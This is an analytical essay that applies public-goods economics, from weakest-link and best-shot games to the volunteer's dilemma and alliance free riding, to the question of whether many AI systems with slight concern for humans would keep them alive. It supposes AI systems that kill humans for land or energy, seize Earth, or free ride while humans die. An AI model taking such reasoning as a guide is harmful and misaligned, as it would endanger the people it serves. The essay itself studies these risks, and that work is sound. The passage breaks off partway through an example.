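If some AI systems care enough to give something up for humans, whether humans survive depends on how the systems' efforts combine. Economists long assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as Cecil's and Dorothy's payments for floor space do. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that many public goods work differently. For some, only the largest contribution matters, and for others only the smallest. The rule by which contributions combine is called the good's aggregation technology.

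### Four rules

Let x₁ to xₙ be the contributions of n parties, and G the amount of the public good that they all get. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the defences of a city to illustrate the first three of these rules:

- Sum: G = x₁ + … + xₙ. Everyone works on the same wall, and its strength depends on the total work.
- Maximum, or best shot: G = max(x₁, …, xₙ). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.
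- Minimum, or weakest link: G = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The height of the wall varies, and attackers come over at the lowest point.
- Threshold: G = 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ is at least T, and 0 otherwise. A bridge, for example, is useless until it reaches the far bank.

Varian was mainly interested in computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Suppose each party values a working system at v and loses c for each unit of effort it makes. If reliability depends on the total effort, or only on the highest effort, the party with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work in Varian's model and the rest free ride. If reliability depends only on the lowest effort, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level, because nobody gains by doing more than that party.

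### Which rule applies to which task

Keeping humans alive involves several tasks, and they follow different rules.

One way AI systems could keep humans alive is to build a refuge, such as the shelter that Greenblatt mentions. If each system has to build its own, the refuge is a best-shot good. Ten refuges without an air supply save nobody, and once one complete refuge exists, a second adds little. If the systems can pool materials and work, the refuge is a threshold good, and it doesn't matter who supplies what as long as the total is large enough. In either case, one system with enough concern and resources can build the refuge alone.

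Limiting heat and pollution on Earth follows the sum rule, because the systems' cutbacks add up. The threshold is the level of heat or pollution at which people can no longer live. If a thousand equal systems are on course to release ten times as much heat as humans can stand, 900 of them would have to shut down, or all of them would have to cut back by 90%. One caring system could do more by shading the planet than by slowing its own industry, since blocking 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would roughly offset an equal amount of waste heat. But if waste heat grew to equal all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the shade would have to block all that sunlight, and nothing would grow outdoors.

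Humans also need the AI systems not to kill them. If any one system could kill everyone, and no other system would stop it, this restraint is a weakest-link good. Each system that refrains gives up whatever land, energy or security it would gain from humans' deaths. Nine systems that refrain can't make up for a tenth that doesn't, even if the tenth is merely indifferent to humans.

Just to survive, then, humans need either a livable Earth or a refuge, and they need every system that could kill them to refrain. The table shows how three AI systems would do at different tasks. A refuge takes 5 units of resources, and each system uses 1 unit by refraining from killing. In every row, the three systems are willing to give up 6 units in total, and each is assumed to give as much as it is willing to.

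| The most that A, B and C would give | One system must build the refuge alone | The systems can pool resources for a refuge | Every system must refrain from killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | humans live | humans live | humans die |
| 2, 2, 2 | humans die | humans live | humans live |
| 4, 2, 0 | humans die | humans live | humans die |

Concentrating concern in one system helps when a single system must build the refuge, but when every system must refrain from harming humans, it helps to spread concern evenly. Pooling efforts looks the most forgiving, but only because the table assumes that no system free rides.

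The number of systems matters in the same way. Suppose each system has an independent 1% chance of caring enough to build a refuge alone. Among 100 systems, the chance that at least one will do it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each system has an independent 1% chance of being willing to kill everyone for some gain, the chance that at least one is willing is also 63%. With 1,000 systems, both chances are above 99.99%. Varian found the same pattern when parties' costs vary. As more parties join, the system they share becomes more reliable if it depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on whoever makes the least effort.

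The conjecture that extra AI systems help, because one of them may care enough, therefore holds when a single system can shelter humans in a refuge, but fails when survival requires every system to refrain from killing them. Both calculations assume that the systems act independently. If the systems are copies of one model, or if developers train them in much the same way, a hundred of them may behave much like one. Adding systems would then have less effect on the chance that at least one rescues humans or that at least one kills them.

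### What people do under each rule

Hirshleifer argued that underprovision is milder for weakest-link goods than for goods where contributions add up, and worse for best-shot goods. A party that gives less than everyone else to a weakest-link good reduces the amount it receives, so it can't free ride. With a best-shot good, any contribution below the largest is wasted, so everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else to contribute.

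Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this by having people play for money under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When players chose in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When players submitted sealed bids at the same time, they got only part of the way to the predicted outcomes.

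The best-shot game shows how strong the temptation to let someone else contribute can be. In the version in Duffy and Feltovich's *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, two players each contribute between 0 and 9 units, and the larger contribution sets the amount of the good for both. If the first player gives nothing, the second does best by giving 4 units, and the first gets a payoff of 7.40 while the second gets 0.80. If the first player gives even 1 unit, the second does best by giving nothing, and the first gets 0.35 while the second gets 2.00. Duffy and Feltovich report that players in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment mostly behaved as predicted, with the first giving about nothing and the second about 4. Prasnikar and Roth got similar results in 1992 when they told players that both had the same payoffs, which Harrison and Hirshleifer had not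 done.

A token contribution in this game is worse than none, because it removes the other player's reason to make a proper one. Similarly, if one AI system sets up a cramped shelter for humans, a second system that would otherwise have built a good one may decide that the problem is solved.

*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) compared the best-shot and sum rules. In the experiment, 126 students played 14 rounds in changing pairs, all with the same payoff table. In the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot games ended exactly as theory predicts for selfish players, with the first player giving nothing and the second buying 8 units. The first player earned $1.14 from such a round and the second earned 35 cents. Under the sum rule, theory again predicted that one player would pay for everything, but this happened in only 17% of the games in which players chose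 in turn and 1% of those in which they chose at the same time. In most of the other games, the players divided the burden more evenly.

Yet the students ended up with about the same amount of the good under each rule. Over those five rounds, they averaged 7.3 units under best shot, 6.6 under the sum with players choosing in turn, and 7.2 under the sum with simultaneous choices. All were far below the 17 units that would have earned a pair the most money. Free riding was much more common under the best-shot rule, but it mostly changed who paid. This is encouraging for humans in a refuge, who have no stake in whether the AI systems share the burden fairly. But a lone contributor stops at the level that suits itself, so humans could survive without much comfort.

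### Why the weakest link is worse for humans than it looks

Even if weakest-link goods suffer least from free riding, restraint from killing humans could still fail because one party is indifferent to the good. In Varian's model, the party with the lowest ratio of value to cost sets the level, so one party that places no value on the good (v = 0) brings the level to zero.

Hirshleifer illustrated the rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike on their own land and the sea floods everyone if the weakest dike breaks. He thought this explained why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But a citizen who neglects their dike gets flooded too, while an AI system that kills humans loses only what it values about them, which may be nothing.

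Even parties that all want a weakest-link good often fail to get it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's encouraging result came from games with two players, and Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, report that later experiments found similar success with three. With larger groups, contributions typically fell quickly to the minimum. In the standard game, each player picks a number k from 1 to 7 and earns 0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k, where m is the lowest number that anyone picked. If all pick 7, each earns 1.30. But if one player picks 1, those who picked 7 earn only 0.10. Picking 1 guarantees 0.70, so a player who doubts even one member of a large group has good reason to pick a low number. Cartwright and colleagues had one member of each group of four choose first, in public. This helped some groups a lot, but most still did badly.

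Doubt could have the same effect on AI systems. Suppose a system would rather humans lived but expects another system to kill them anyway. Holding back would then achieve nothing, and if its only concern for humans is whether they live, it may as well take their land before the other system does.

Uncertainty about how much restraint is enough can make failure more likely when every member of a group must do enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) gave each member of a ten-person group 20 tokens and charged everyone €15 if the group missed a target. When every member had to contribute at least 15 tokens, groups that had exchanged non-binding pledges were highly successful. When the required contribution was a random number between 10 and 20, unknown to the players, groups almost always failed. Other groups only had to reach a total, either 150 tokens or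 a random number between 100 and 200, and the uncertainty made no significant difference to their success. When only the total matters, members who contribute more can make up for one who contributes less.

AI systems might predict one another far better than students in a laboratory can, and might therefore avoid this kind of failure. But if a system is indifferent to humans, better prediction would only let the others foresee the killing, not help them prevent it.

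### Rules in between, and building a wall

Few real tasks fit one of these rules exactly. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a range of cases between the sum and the weakest link, in which one ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own weight. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, covered both sides of the sum with a single formula. With equal weights it is

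G = [(x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ)/n]^(1/r).

If three parties contribute 1, 4 and 4, G is the ordinary average, 3, when r is 1. When r is −1, G is 2 because the small contribution counts for more, and as r falls further, G approaches the smallest contribution, 1. When r is 2, G is about 3.3, and as r rises further, G approaches the largest contribution, 4.

Refuges are probably on the best-shot side but not a pure best-shot good, since smaller shelters are useful as spares if the largest one fails. The difference may not matter much, because Cornes and Hartley show, for a common form of preferences, that once r is high enough the possible equilibria are exactly those of a pure best-shot good.

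Looking after Earth's ecosystems could resemble a weakest-link task, in which the smallest contribution determines the outcome. If each AI system manages one region, people can move away from a neglected region, but well-kept regions can't fully replace it. Because others can partly make up for what a party fails to do, each party has a reason to free ride, and the result can be worse than in a pure weakest-link task. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, identical parties would all be best off if each gave half its income. Under a rule very close to the weakest link, two parties each give a third of their income, and ten parties each give only an eleventh.

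A caring party may also be able to change which rule applies to it. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a worried citizen in the story of Anarchia could build a dike all the way round their own land. If two people split a square island down the middle, each has a coast as long as two sides of the square, and a dike along the inland boundary adds a third side. The worried citizen can therefore stay dry whatever the neighbour does by building half as much again.

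An AI system that could guard a refuge against all the others would be doing the equivalent of building an extra wall against the sea. That one system could provide both shelter and safety, so the humans inside would no longer depend on the restraint of the least caring system. But defending the refuge could add far more than 50% to the resources needed, because a hostile AI system, unlike the sea, would search for gaps. The defences also wouldn't protect Earth's climate from the heat the other systems produce.

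## If every AI system cares a little, will any of them pay?

In the example of three AI systems pooling resources for a refuge, none of them free rides. The simplest case that allows for free riding is a group of n systems with equal resources and equal concern for humans. They decide separately whether to contribute, and they care only whether humans live, not who provides the resources.

### When each system chooses how much to give

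Bergstrom, Blume and Varian modelled this kind of choice in 1986. In *On the private provision of public goods*, each person divides an income between private things and a public good, taking what the others give as fixed. Suppose each AI system has resources w and spends g of them on humans, and all the systems together spend G. Each system ranks outcomes by the value of

(1 − a) ln(w − g) + a ln(G),

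where a is the weight it gives to humans. The logarithms mean that every doubling adds the same value, whether a system starts with a little or a lot.

A system gains by giving more until one further unit is worth the same to it kept or given away, which happens when (1 − a)/(w − g) = a/G. If the other systems give H in total, this works out to

g = aw − (1 − a)H,

or to nothing if the right-hand side is negative. With no other givers, the system spends aw. So a is the share of its resources that it would spend on humans if nobody else did, which is close to the measure of concern that Christiano suggested. For every unit the others give, the system cuts its own contribution by 1 − a, which is almost a whole unit when a is tiny.

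Since the systems are equal, H is (n − 1)g, and the total comes to

G = naw/(n(1 − a) + a).

For small a, this total is close to aw, however many systems there are. If the systems jointly chose one amount for each of them to contribute, each would give aw and the total would be naw. Deciding separately therefore reduces the total by a factor of about n.

Suppose each system has a trillion units of resources and places a weight of one in a billion on humans. A system on its own would spend 1,000 units on humans. Two systems would spend about 500 each, and a thousand would spend about one each, so the total would stay at about 1,000. If the thousand systems decided together, they would spend a million units.

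If keeping humans alive takes one part in 10 billion of all resources, it takes 100,000 of the thousand systems' 10¹⁵ units. If the systems decided together, they would spend ten times what is needed, as would a single owner of everything that gave humans the same weight. If they decided separately, they would spend in total only 1% of what is needed, or about 10⁻¹² of all resources. That might keep 80 million of 8 billion people alive if it went to many separate shelters, but everyone would die if survival required one large shelter.

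The harm comes from dividing a given amount of resources among more owners. If new systems arrive with their own resources and keeping humans alive still takes 100,000 units, the new systems don't make things worse, but they add almost nothing to the total contributed.

The systems also could not settle into a better pattern of giving, because Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that models like this one have only one Nash equilibrium. The main condition for this result is that a party with more resources would want more of the public good, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. They also show that moving resources between contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged as long as all of them keep contributing, so small inequalities between AI systems would not help humans either.

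The result depends on how the systems value resources. Forethought worked through cases in which value rises with a power of the resources spent, and found that separate owners who cannot coordinate spend the least on the shared good. If value rises with the square root of resources instead of the logarithm, Forethought's equations imply that a thousand separate systems would spend about a thousandth of what one owner would, as long as the amounts are small. If the thousand systems coordinated, they would spend about a thousand times as much as the one owner, because each unit a system gave up would bring a thousand units of spending on humans.

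Forethought also considers people who spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goods, regardless of how much that spending achieves. Many donors seem to behave this way, since they rarely change how much they give when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. An AI system that always spent a billionth of its resources on humans, whatever the others spent, would not free ride, and a thousand of them would provide the full million units. But such a system would have to care about something besides the outcome, such as its own giving.

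### When one payer is enough

A system's contribution may be all or nothing, as when one system either builds a refuge or doesn't. Diekmann (1985) analysed such choices in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n parties values a good at v, and any one of them can provide it at a cost of c, which is less than v. A party that provides the good ends up with v − c. A party that doesn't gets v if someone else provides it and nothing if nobody does. A system therefore does best to provide the good if no other system will, and to hold back if another will.

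There are n equilibria in which exactly one known system pays and the others free ride. Humans are certain to live in all of them, so it makes no difference to humans which system pays. But the systems have to settle on a payer, and *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015) points out that identical parties that can't communicate will struggle to do this, since each would rather another paid. AI systems might solve this if something obvious singled one of them out, such as already running the habitat where most humans lived.

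If nothing singles one out, the natural equilibrium to consider is the one in which every system pays with the same probability. Let q be the probability that a given system doesn't pay. A system is willing to leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it:

v − c = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/v. The left-hand side is the chance that all the other systems fail to pay, so that chance is exactly c/v. For humans to die, the last system must fail to pay too, and the chance of that outcome is

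qⁿ = (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows results for a refuge that costs half its value to each system, and for one that costs a hundredth of that value.

| Number of systems | Each pays, if c/v = 0.5 | Nobody pays, if c/v = 0.5 | Each pays, if c/v = 0.01 | Nobody pays, if c/v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 49.97% | 0.5% | 0.995% |

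As the number of systems grows, it becomes more likely that none of them pays, but the probability never exceeds c/v. If it did, each system would do better by paying, and some would switch. With c/v at 0.01, humans face a risk of at most 1%, even among a million systems.

The systems gain nothing on average by waiting for one another. Each expects a payoff of v − c, the same as it would get by building the refuge itself.

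### What people do in larger groups

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) distinguishes two predictions of the model. As a group grows, each member should become less likely to help, and it should also become less likely that anyone helps at all. Experiments tend to support the first prediction but not the second.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested groups of 2 to 12 people and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, yet rounds with no volunteers became rarer. They attribute this to random variation in people's choices. If each person has even a small chance of volunteering when theory predicts they won't, a large group will probably include someone who does.

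Groups of about 100 did far better than the theory predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people each decided once whether to volunteer. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8 depending on the version. In the equilibrium where everyone volunteers with the same probability, fewer than 1% of people in the largest groups should volunteer, and these groups should have no volunteer about half the time at €5 and 80% of the time at €8. About a fifth actually volunteered. All 16 groups with at least 15 members had a volunteer, compared with 67% of groups of three at €5 and 41% at €8.

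Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, found no effect of team size on volunteering among more than 2,000 online workers. The workers tended to volunteer more when they believed others were volunteering, even when this was very wasteful, whereas free riders would volunteer less.

In these experiments, the volunteers received money from the good they paid for. AI systems with residual concern would instead be giving something up to help someone else. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) tested a situation closer to this. A "victim" began with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Before each round, the bystanders chose how long to wait before stepping in.

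| Number of bystanders | Average wait chosen by a bystander | Bystanders who would never help | Victims helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 seconds | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 9.5 seconds | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11.0 seconds | 35% | 98% |

(The averages count a bystander who would never help as waiting 20 seconds.) People did free ride, mostly by waiting to see if someone else would act first, but victims were better off with more bystanders. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from an experiment on giving. People gave less often when others could give too, but the recipient still ended up with more.

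Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences between people. About 30% of the bystanders never helped, and a group of four is much less likely than a single person to consist entirely of such people. Another paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), turns this into a rule for cases where one person's sacrifice is enough. The right thing is more likely to happen with one individual in charge if most individuals would do it when alone, and with a group if most would not.

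These results are good news for humans only if AI systems resemble the people in the experiments. People differ in how willing they are to help, but a thousand copies of one model would be more like the identical parties in the theory. AI systems may also make fewer of the random errors that Goeree and colleagues think produced volunteers in their larger groups. The economics students in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment volunteered significantly less than the others, which hints at a similar effect among humans.

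Waiting is also more dangerous when the victims can die. In Campos-Mercade's experiment, lone bystanders helped immediately 61% of the time, but when there were two or four bystanders, only 34% of victims got immediate help. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, described by Kopányi-Peuker, groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but roughly two thirds of those investments came in the last moments. If AI industry were heating the planet while each system waited for another to start building a refuge, help at the last moment might come too late.

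### When every share is needed

Now suppose the refuge is too expensive for any one system, but the n systems have settled on equal shares of its cost, T. Each share is T/n, and the refuge exists only if every system pays. If a system expects all the others to pay, it is what economists call pivotal, because its own share decides whether humans live. It therefore compares T/n with v, the full value it places on human survival, and pays if v is larger.

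In the thousand-system example, the refuge requires 100,000 units, so each system's share is 100. Each is willing to give up about 1,000 units to keep humans alive, so each contributes its share and humans live. When each could adjust its own contribution, the same systems contributed only 1% of what was needed, because giving a little less made humans only slightly worse off. Here, a system that gave a little less would kill all humans.

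But humans may still die. If a system expects the others to contribute nothing, it keeps its own 100 units, because they wouldn't be enough to save humanity. Whenever v is more than one share but less than the total needed, it is an equilibrium for every system to contribute its share and also for none to contribute. Which one occurs depends on what the systems expect of one another.

Refunds make the better outcome easier to reach. If every system gets its share back when the total falls short, pledging is safe, and any system that thinks the others might all pledge has a reason to pledge too. Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee tested refunds with small groups of people in *Voluntary Contribution Games* (1991). The players chose how much to contribute towards a fixed target and got their money back if the group missed it. The groups reached the target most of the time, even though nobody had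 assigned the players shares.

The threshold experiments in a review that Kopányi-Peuker cites had groups of at most ten, far smaller than a group of a thousand AI systems. With more parties, it is more likely that at least one refuses, either because it is indifferent to humans or because it has made a mistake, and a scheme that needs everybody fails if even one refuses.

Free riding returns if a scheme can succeed despite a few refusals. In one of Forethought's examples, 1,000 people can each promise a dollar towards a good that all of them value slightly, and the promises take effect if at least 900 sign. Success would give each signer $9 worth of benefit for $1. Yet a person's signature changes the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign. If fewer do, it has no effect, and if more do, the signer spends a dollar on a good they would have received anyway. In an equilibrium where everyone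 signs with the same probability, the scheme succeeds only about a third of the time. Binding agreements might solve this problem, but the AI systems would first have to reach them.

### How large a margin is enough

In all three models, the outcome depends on how the number of systems compares with a ratio called the margin. The margin is the share of its own resources that a system would give up to keep humans alive, divided by the share of all resources needed to do so. In the example, the margin is ten, because each system would give up a billionth of its own resources and keeping humans alive takes a ten-billionth of all resources.

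A system that owns 1/n of all resources would have to give up n times as large a share of them to pay the whole cost alone as it would if all the systems split the cost. If the margin is below one, humans die even if the systems cooperate perfectly. If it is between one and n, the systems would pay together but none would pay alone, so free riding kills humans unless the systems find a way to share the cost. If the margin is greater than n, any one system would pay the whole cost rather than let humans die. The ratio c/v in the volunteer's dilemma is then n divided by the margin, and the chance that nobody pays is no higher than that ratio.

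With a thousand equal systems and a survival cost of one part in 10 billion of all resources, the results are as follows.

| Share of its resources each system would give up | Margin | If they share the cost | If they decide separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 | humans die | humans die |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 | humans live | humans die |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | humans live | about a 10% chance that nobody pays |
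| 10⁻³ | 10 million | humans live | about a 0.01% chance that nobody pays |

(The last two figures are for a refuge that one system can build. If the systems could adjust their contributions instead, they would provide enough in both of those rows.)

This weakens the argument that AI systems would keep humans alive because doing so would take few resources, but it doesn't defeat it. Slight caring in Greenblatt's sense may be plenty if one system owns everything, but if a thousand equal systems decide separately, each would have to care a thousand times as much to have the same effect. Greenblatt also considers it possible that the systems would care much more, enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to humans. Free riding among a thousand systems would then do almost no harm, at least if one of them could keep humanity alive by itself.

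Free riding also affects what kind of survival humans could expect. Suppose 20 equal systems would each give up to a billionth of their resources, and that a livable Earth takes one part in 10 billion of all resources while a shelter takes one part in 100 billion. Together the systems would give ten times what the Earth takes, but each would give only half of what it takes, so none would provide it alone. Any of them would provide the shelter alone, though the chance that nobody builds it is about 18%. Humans might therefore end up in a shelter even though all 20 systems would have preferred to contribute a fair share each and leave them the Earth.

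## Does the most powerful AI system's concern settle the matter?

Real AI systems would probably differ in how much they own and how much they care about humans, and one large owner could change the outcome. Twenty equal systems might all leave Earth's upkeep to one another, but a system that owned half of everything might gain enough from human survival to maintain Earth alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) called a group with such a member "privileged". The member with the most at stake contributes nearly everything, while the others benefit and contribute little or nothing, a pattern known as the exploitation of the great by the small.

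*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) uses "larger" for the party that places the higher absolute value on the shared good. If "great" meant powerful instead, humans would depend on whatever the most powerful AI system wanted. In the paper's example, two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face a common enemy and can buy defence at the same price. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much defence as it wants, Little Atlantis has more than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. An ally could value defence more because it is wealthier or because it is more worried about the enemy. If two allies have equal incomes, the more worried one pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits.

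### Concern multiplied by power

The model of equal systems can show what happens when resources (w) and concern (a) both vary. In that model, a system spends aw − (1 − a)H on humans when the others spend H. It therefore stops contributing when the others' spending reaches

aw/(1 − a).

Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, call this amount a party's "free rider inducing supply" and use it to work out who contributes. They rank the parties from the highest amount to the lowest. The top party always contributes. For each party after that, they check whether the parties ranked above it have enough resources to sustain the amount at which it would stop contributing. If they do, that party and every party below it are free riders.

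When concern is slight, this list of contributors almost always contains only one system. Suppose the top system has a trillion units of resources and a weight on humans of one in a billion, so it would spend 1,000 units if it were alone. Andreoni and McGuire prove that adding more parties can't reduce the total, so the total is at least 1,000. But the top system stops contributing once the total reaches 1,000.000001 units, and all the others stop at lower totals, so the total can't exceed that. A second system with the same concern and 1% fewer resources would stop at a total of 990, so it contributes nothing. Equal systems share the contribution only because they are exactly equal.

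The payer need not be the most powerful system. Here are three systems in a world where keeping humans alive takes one part in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰) of all resources:

| System | Share of all resources | Weight on humans | What it would spend alone, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| B | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| C | 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

Whether humans survive depends on a system's concern multiplied by its power. B spends about 10⁻⁸ of all resources on humans, a hundred times what they need, and A and C spend nothing on them. If A owned everything, it would spend only 1% of what humans need, and they would die.

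Power still matters a lot. A has 60 times B's resources, so A would be the one to keep humanity alive if it cared even a sixtieth as much as B does. But guesses about how much AI systems would care range from less than a trillionth of their resources to more than a thousandth, a billionfold difference. Unless power is spread just as unevenly, the system that keeps humanity alive is more likely to be unusually caring than unusually powerful.

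B can't easily make the others contribute. It could threaten to stop contributing itself, but it would lose more than they would if humans died, so the threat isn't very credible. Olson and Zeckhauser thought small allies had the same bargaining advantage over large ones.

### Does anyone behave like this?

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in this model the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The textbook chapter *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* goes through the case in which people differ only in wealth. Since they have the same tastes and share the same public good, all the givers keep the same amount for themselves and give away the rest. Anyone with less than that amount gives nothing. In a large population, only the very richest give. When tastes differ too, the givers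 are the people whose demand for the good is strongest.

Andreoni thought this showed that the model described charity poorly. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) recounts his evidence. More than 85% of American households gave to charity, and an extra dollar of government spending reduced private giving by only 5 to 28 cents, whereas the model predicts a reduction of nearly a dollar. One explanation is that people value the act of giving as well as its results.

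Chung's own explanation is that people care most about different causes. If one donor mainly supports journalism and another mainly supports animal rights, neither can rely on the other to fund their favourite cause. AI systems could divide humans' needs in a similar way, with one providing food and air because it cares most about people's health and another preserving forests because it cares most about wild places. Free riding returns in Chung's model when many donors share each favourite cause. It would also return among AI systems if they all cared mainly about whether humans were alive.

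Experiments also cast doubt on the model. When Buckley and Croson (2006) gave members of a group different amounts of money, the poorer members contributed as much as the richer ones, and so gave up a larger share of what they had.

Military alliances are the classic real-world test. Olson and Zeckhauser compared the defence spending of 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.49. For common depots and pipelines, where members had negotiated the percentage each would pay, the smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their incomes. That fits the theory, since an ally that pays a fixed percentage of every addition can't leave the whole cost to others. But the smaller members also benefited more, because most of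 the depots and pipelines were on their territory.

Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7%, more than any other ally except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that an ally's forces can also serve purely national aims, such as Portugal's campaign against the independence movement in Angola.

Later studies found a weaker pattern. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, report that the correlation had fallen to 0.099 by 1975. They argue that such correlations are weak evidence of free riding anyway, because the United States has military interests worldwide and would outspend Denmark even if NATO didn't exist. They instead measured how much each smaller ally raised its spending when the United States or the Soviet Union did, from 1956 to 1988. By this measure, nearly all of these allies free rode, but the smallest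 did so no more than the medium-sized ones. With Portugal excluded, allies close to the Soviet bloc free rode less. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's economy free ride.

Recent figures show that NATO's largest member is not the one most concerned about defence. In 2025 the United States had 52% of the alliance's total GDP and paid 60% of its defence spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. But ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) lists Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland as the four members that will spend the largest share of GDP in 2026, between 4.7% and 5.3%, while the United States spends a little over 3%. These four are small or medium-sized economies that border Russia.

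So big spenders do seem to attract free riders, and worry as well as wealth affects what members spend, but smaller members don't reliably pay less. AI systems might follow the theory more closely than countries do. Lithuania's army protects Lithuania first, whereas an AI system that feeds humans may gain nothing except that humans stay alive. Defence also takes a noticeable share of a country's income, so even the keenest ally leaves something for others to do. A system that uses only a millionth of its resources would have little reason to hold back, so it might leave nothing for the others to do.

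### A powerful system that is in the way

In the example so far, A is nearly indifferent to humans and leaves them alone. That indifference does humans no harm if they live in a refuge that B runs, but it does if they need a livable Earth. Suppose AI industry is on course to release ten times as much heat as humans can stand, and A, with 60% of the resources, releases 60% of the heat. A's heat alone is six times the limit, so Earth becomes unlivable even if every other system shuts down. Slowing down for a month would lose A about one part in 60 billion of its resources, which is about 17 times as much as it would give up for humans. A therefore doesn't slow down, and a refuge is the best that B can offer. In this case, the most powerful system's concern settles whether humans keep the Earth, but not whether they survive.

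A might also want Earth itself, like the system in Christiano's example that wants to turn it into a giant data centre. Suppose having Earth is worth a millionth of all resources to A, and B would give up at most a hundred-millionth to keep humans there. Then B can't offer A enough to leave Earth alone, and A is too strong for B to keep out. If B has time, it could still move the humans somewhere A doesn't want.

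Moving humans won't help if A wants them dead. Even a slight preference for killing them could do a great deal of damage, because A's power magnifies the effects of ill will as well as concern. A could match everything B spends on keeping humans alive by spending one part in 60 million of its own resources on killing them. B would then have to defend humans from A as well as feed them.

### If the payer falls behind

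Relying on one system to provide for humans is risky if power shifts. Suppose B's share of all resources gradually shrinks. Once it falls below 0.1%, B would provide less than C would, and C takes over supporting humans. Humans then get a tenth of what B originally provided, which is still ten times what they need. Without C, A would be next and would provide less than 1% of what they need. Humans are therefore safer if the second and third systems in the ranking would also provide enough, even though those systems contribute nothing while B remains powerful.

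A sudden collapse is more dangerous than a slow decline. C may have no refuge ready and may not have been watching, since B had always dealt with the problem. People in a sealed habitat could die before C had built one.

B can gain resources even as its share shrinks. If its share drops from 1% to 0.001% while the systems' total resources grow a millionfold, B ends up with a thousand times as much and can support humans more easily. But much stronger rivals might take B's resources, including the refuge.

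Spending a tiny share of its resources on humans would barely set B back, although a participant in the 2024 LessWrong discussion suggested that competition would gradually eliminate small amounts of concern. Spending a millionth every year for a thousand years would leave B with only about 0.1% less than it would otherwise have. Spending a thousandth every year would leave a system with about 63% less. Competition is therefore a much bigger threat to strong concern than to slight concern, at least if a system spends in proportion to how much it cares.

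### Guessing who will pay

The ranking method assumes that every system knows what the others own and how much they care. Resources might be fairly easy to observe, but concern is harder, and a system that hopes to free ride has a reason to understate its own. If B wrongly believed that A's weight on humans was one in 10 million, it would expect A to spend six times as much as B was willing to. B would then wait for A to help, and A would not. B could correct the mistake when it saw that nobody was feeding the humans, but they might die before then.

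*Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988) analyses all-or-nothing public goods when people don't know exactly how altruistic the others are. A small example shows how humans can die because of this uncertainty. Suppose a refuge costs 1 unit, and either of two AI systems could build it. Each system values human survival at between 0 and 4 units, with every value equally likely, and knows only its own value. Both must decide at the same time.

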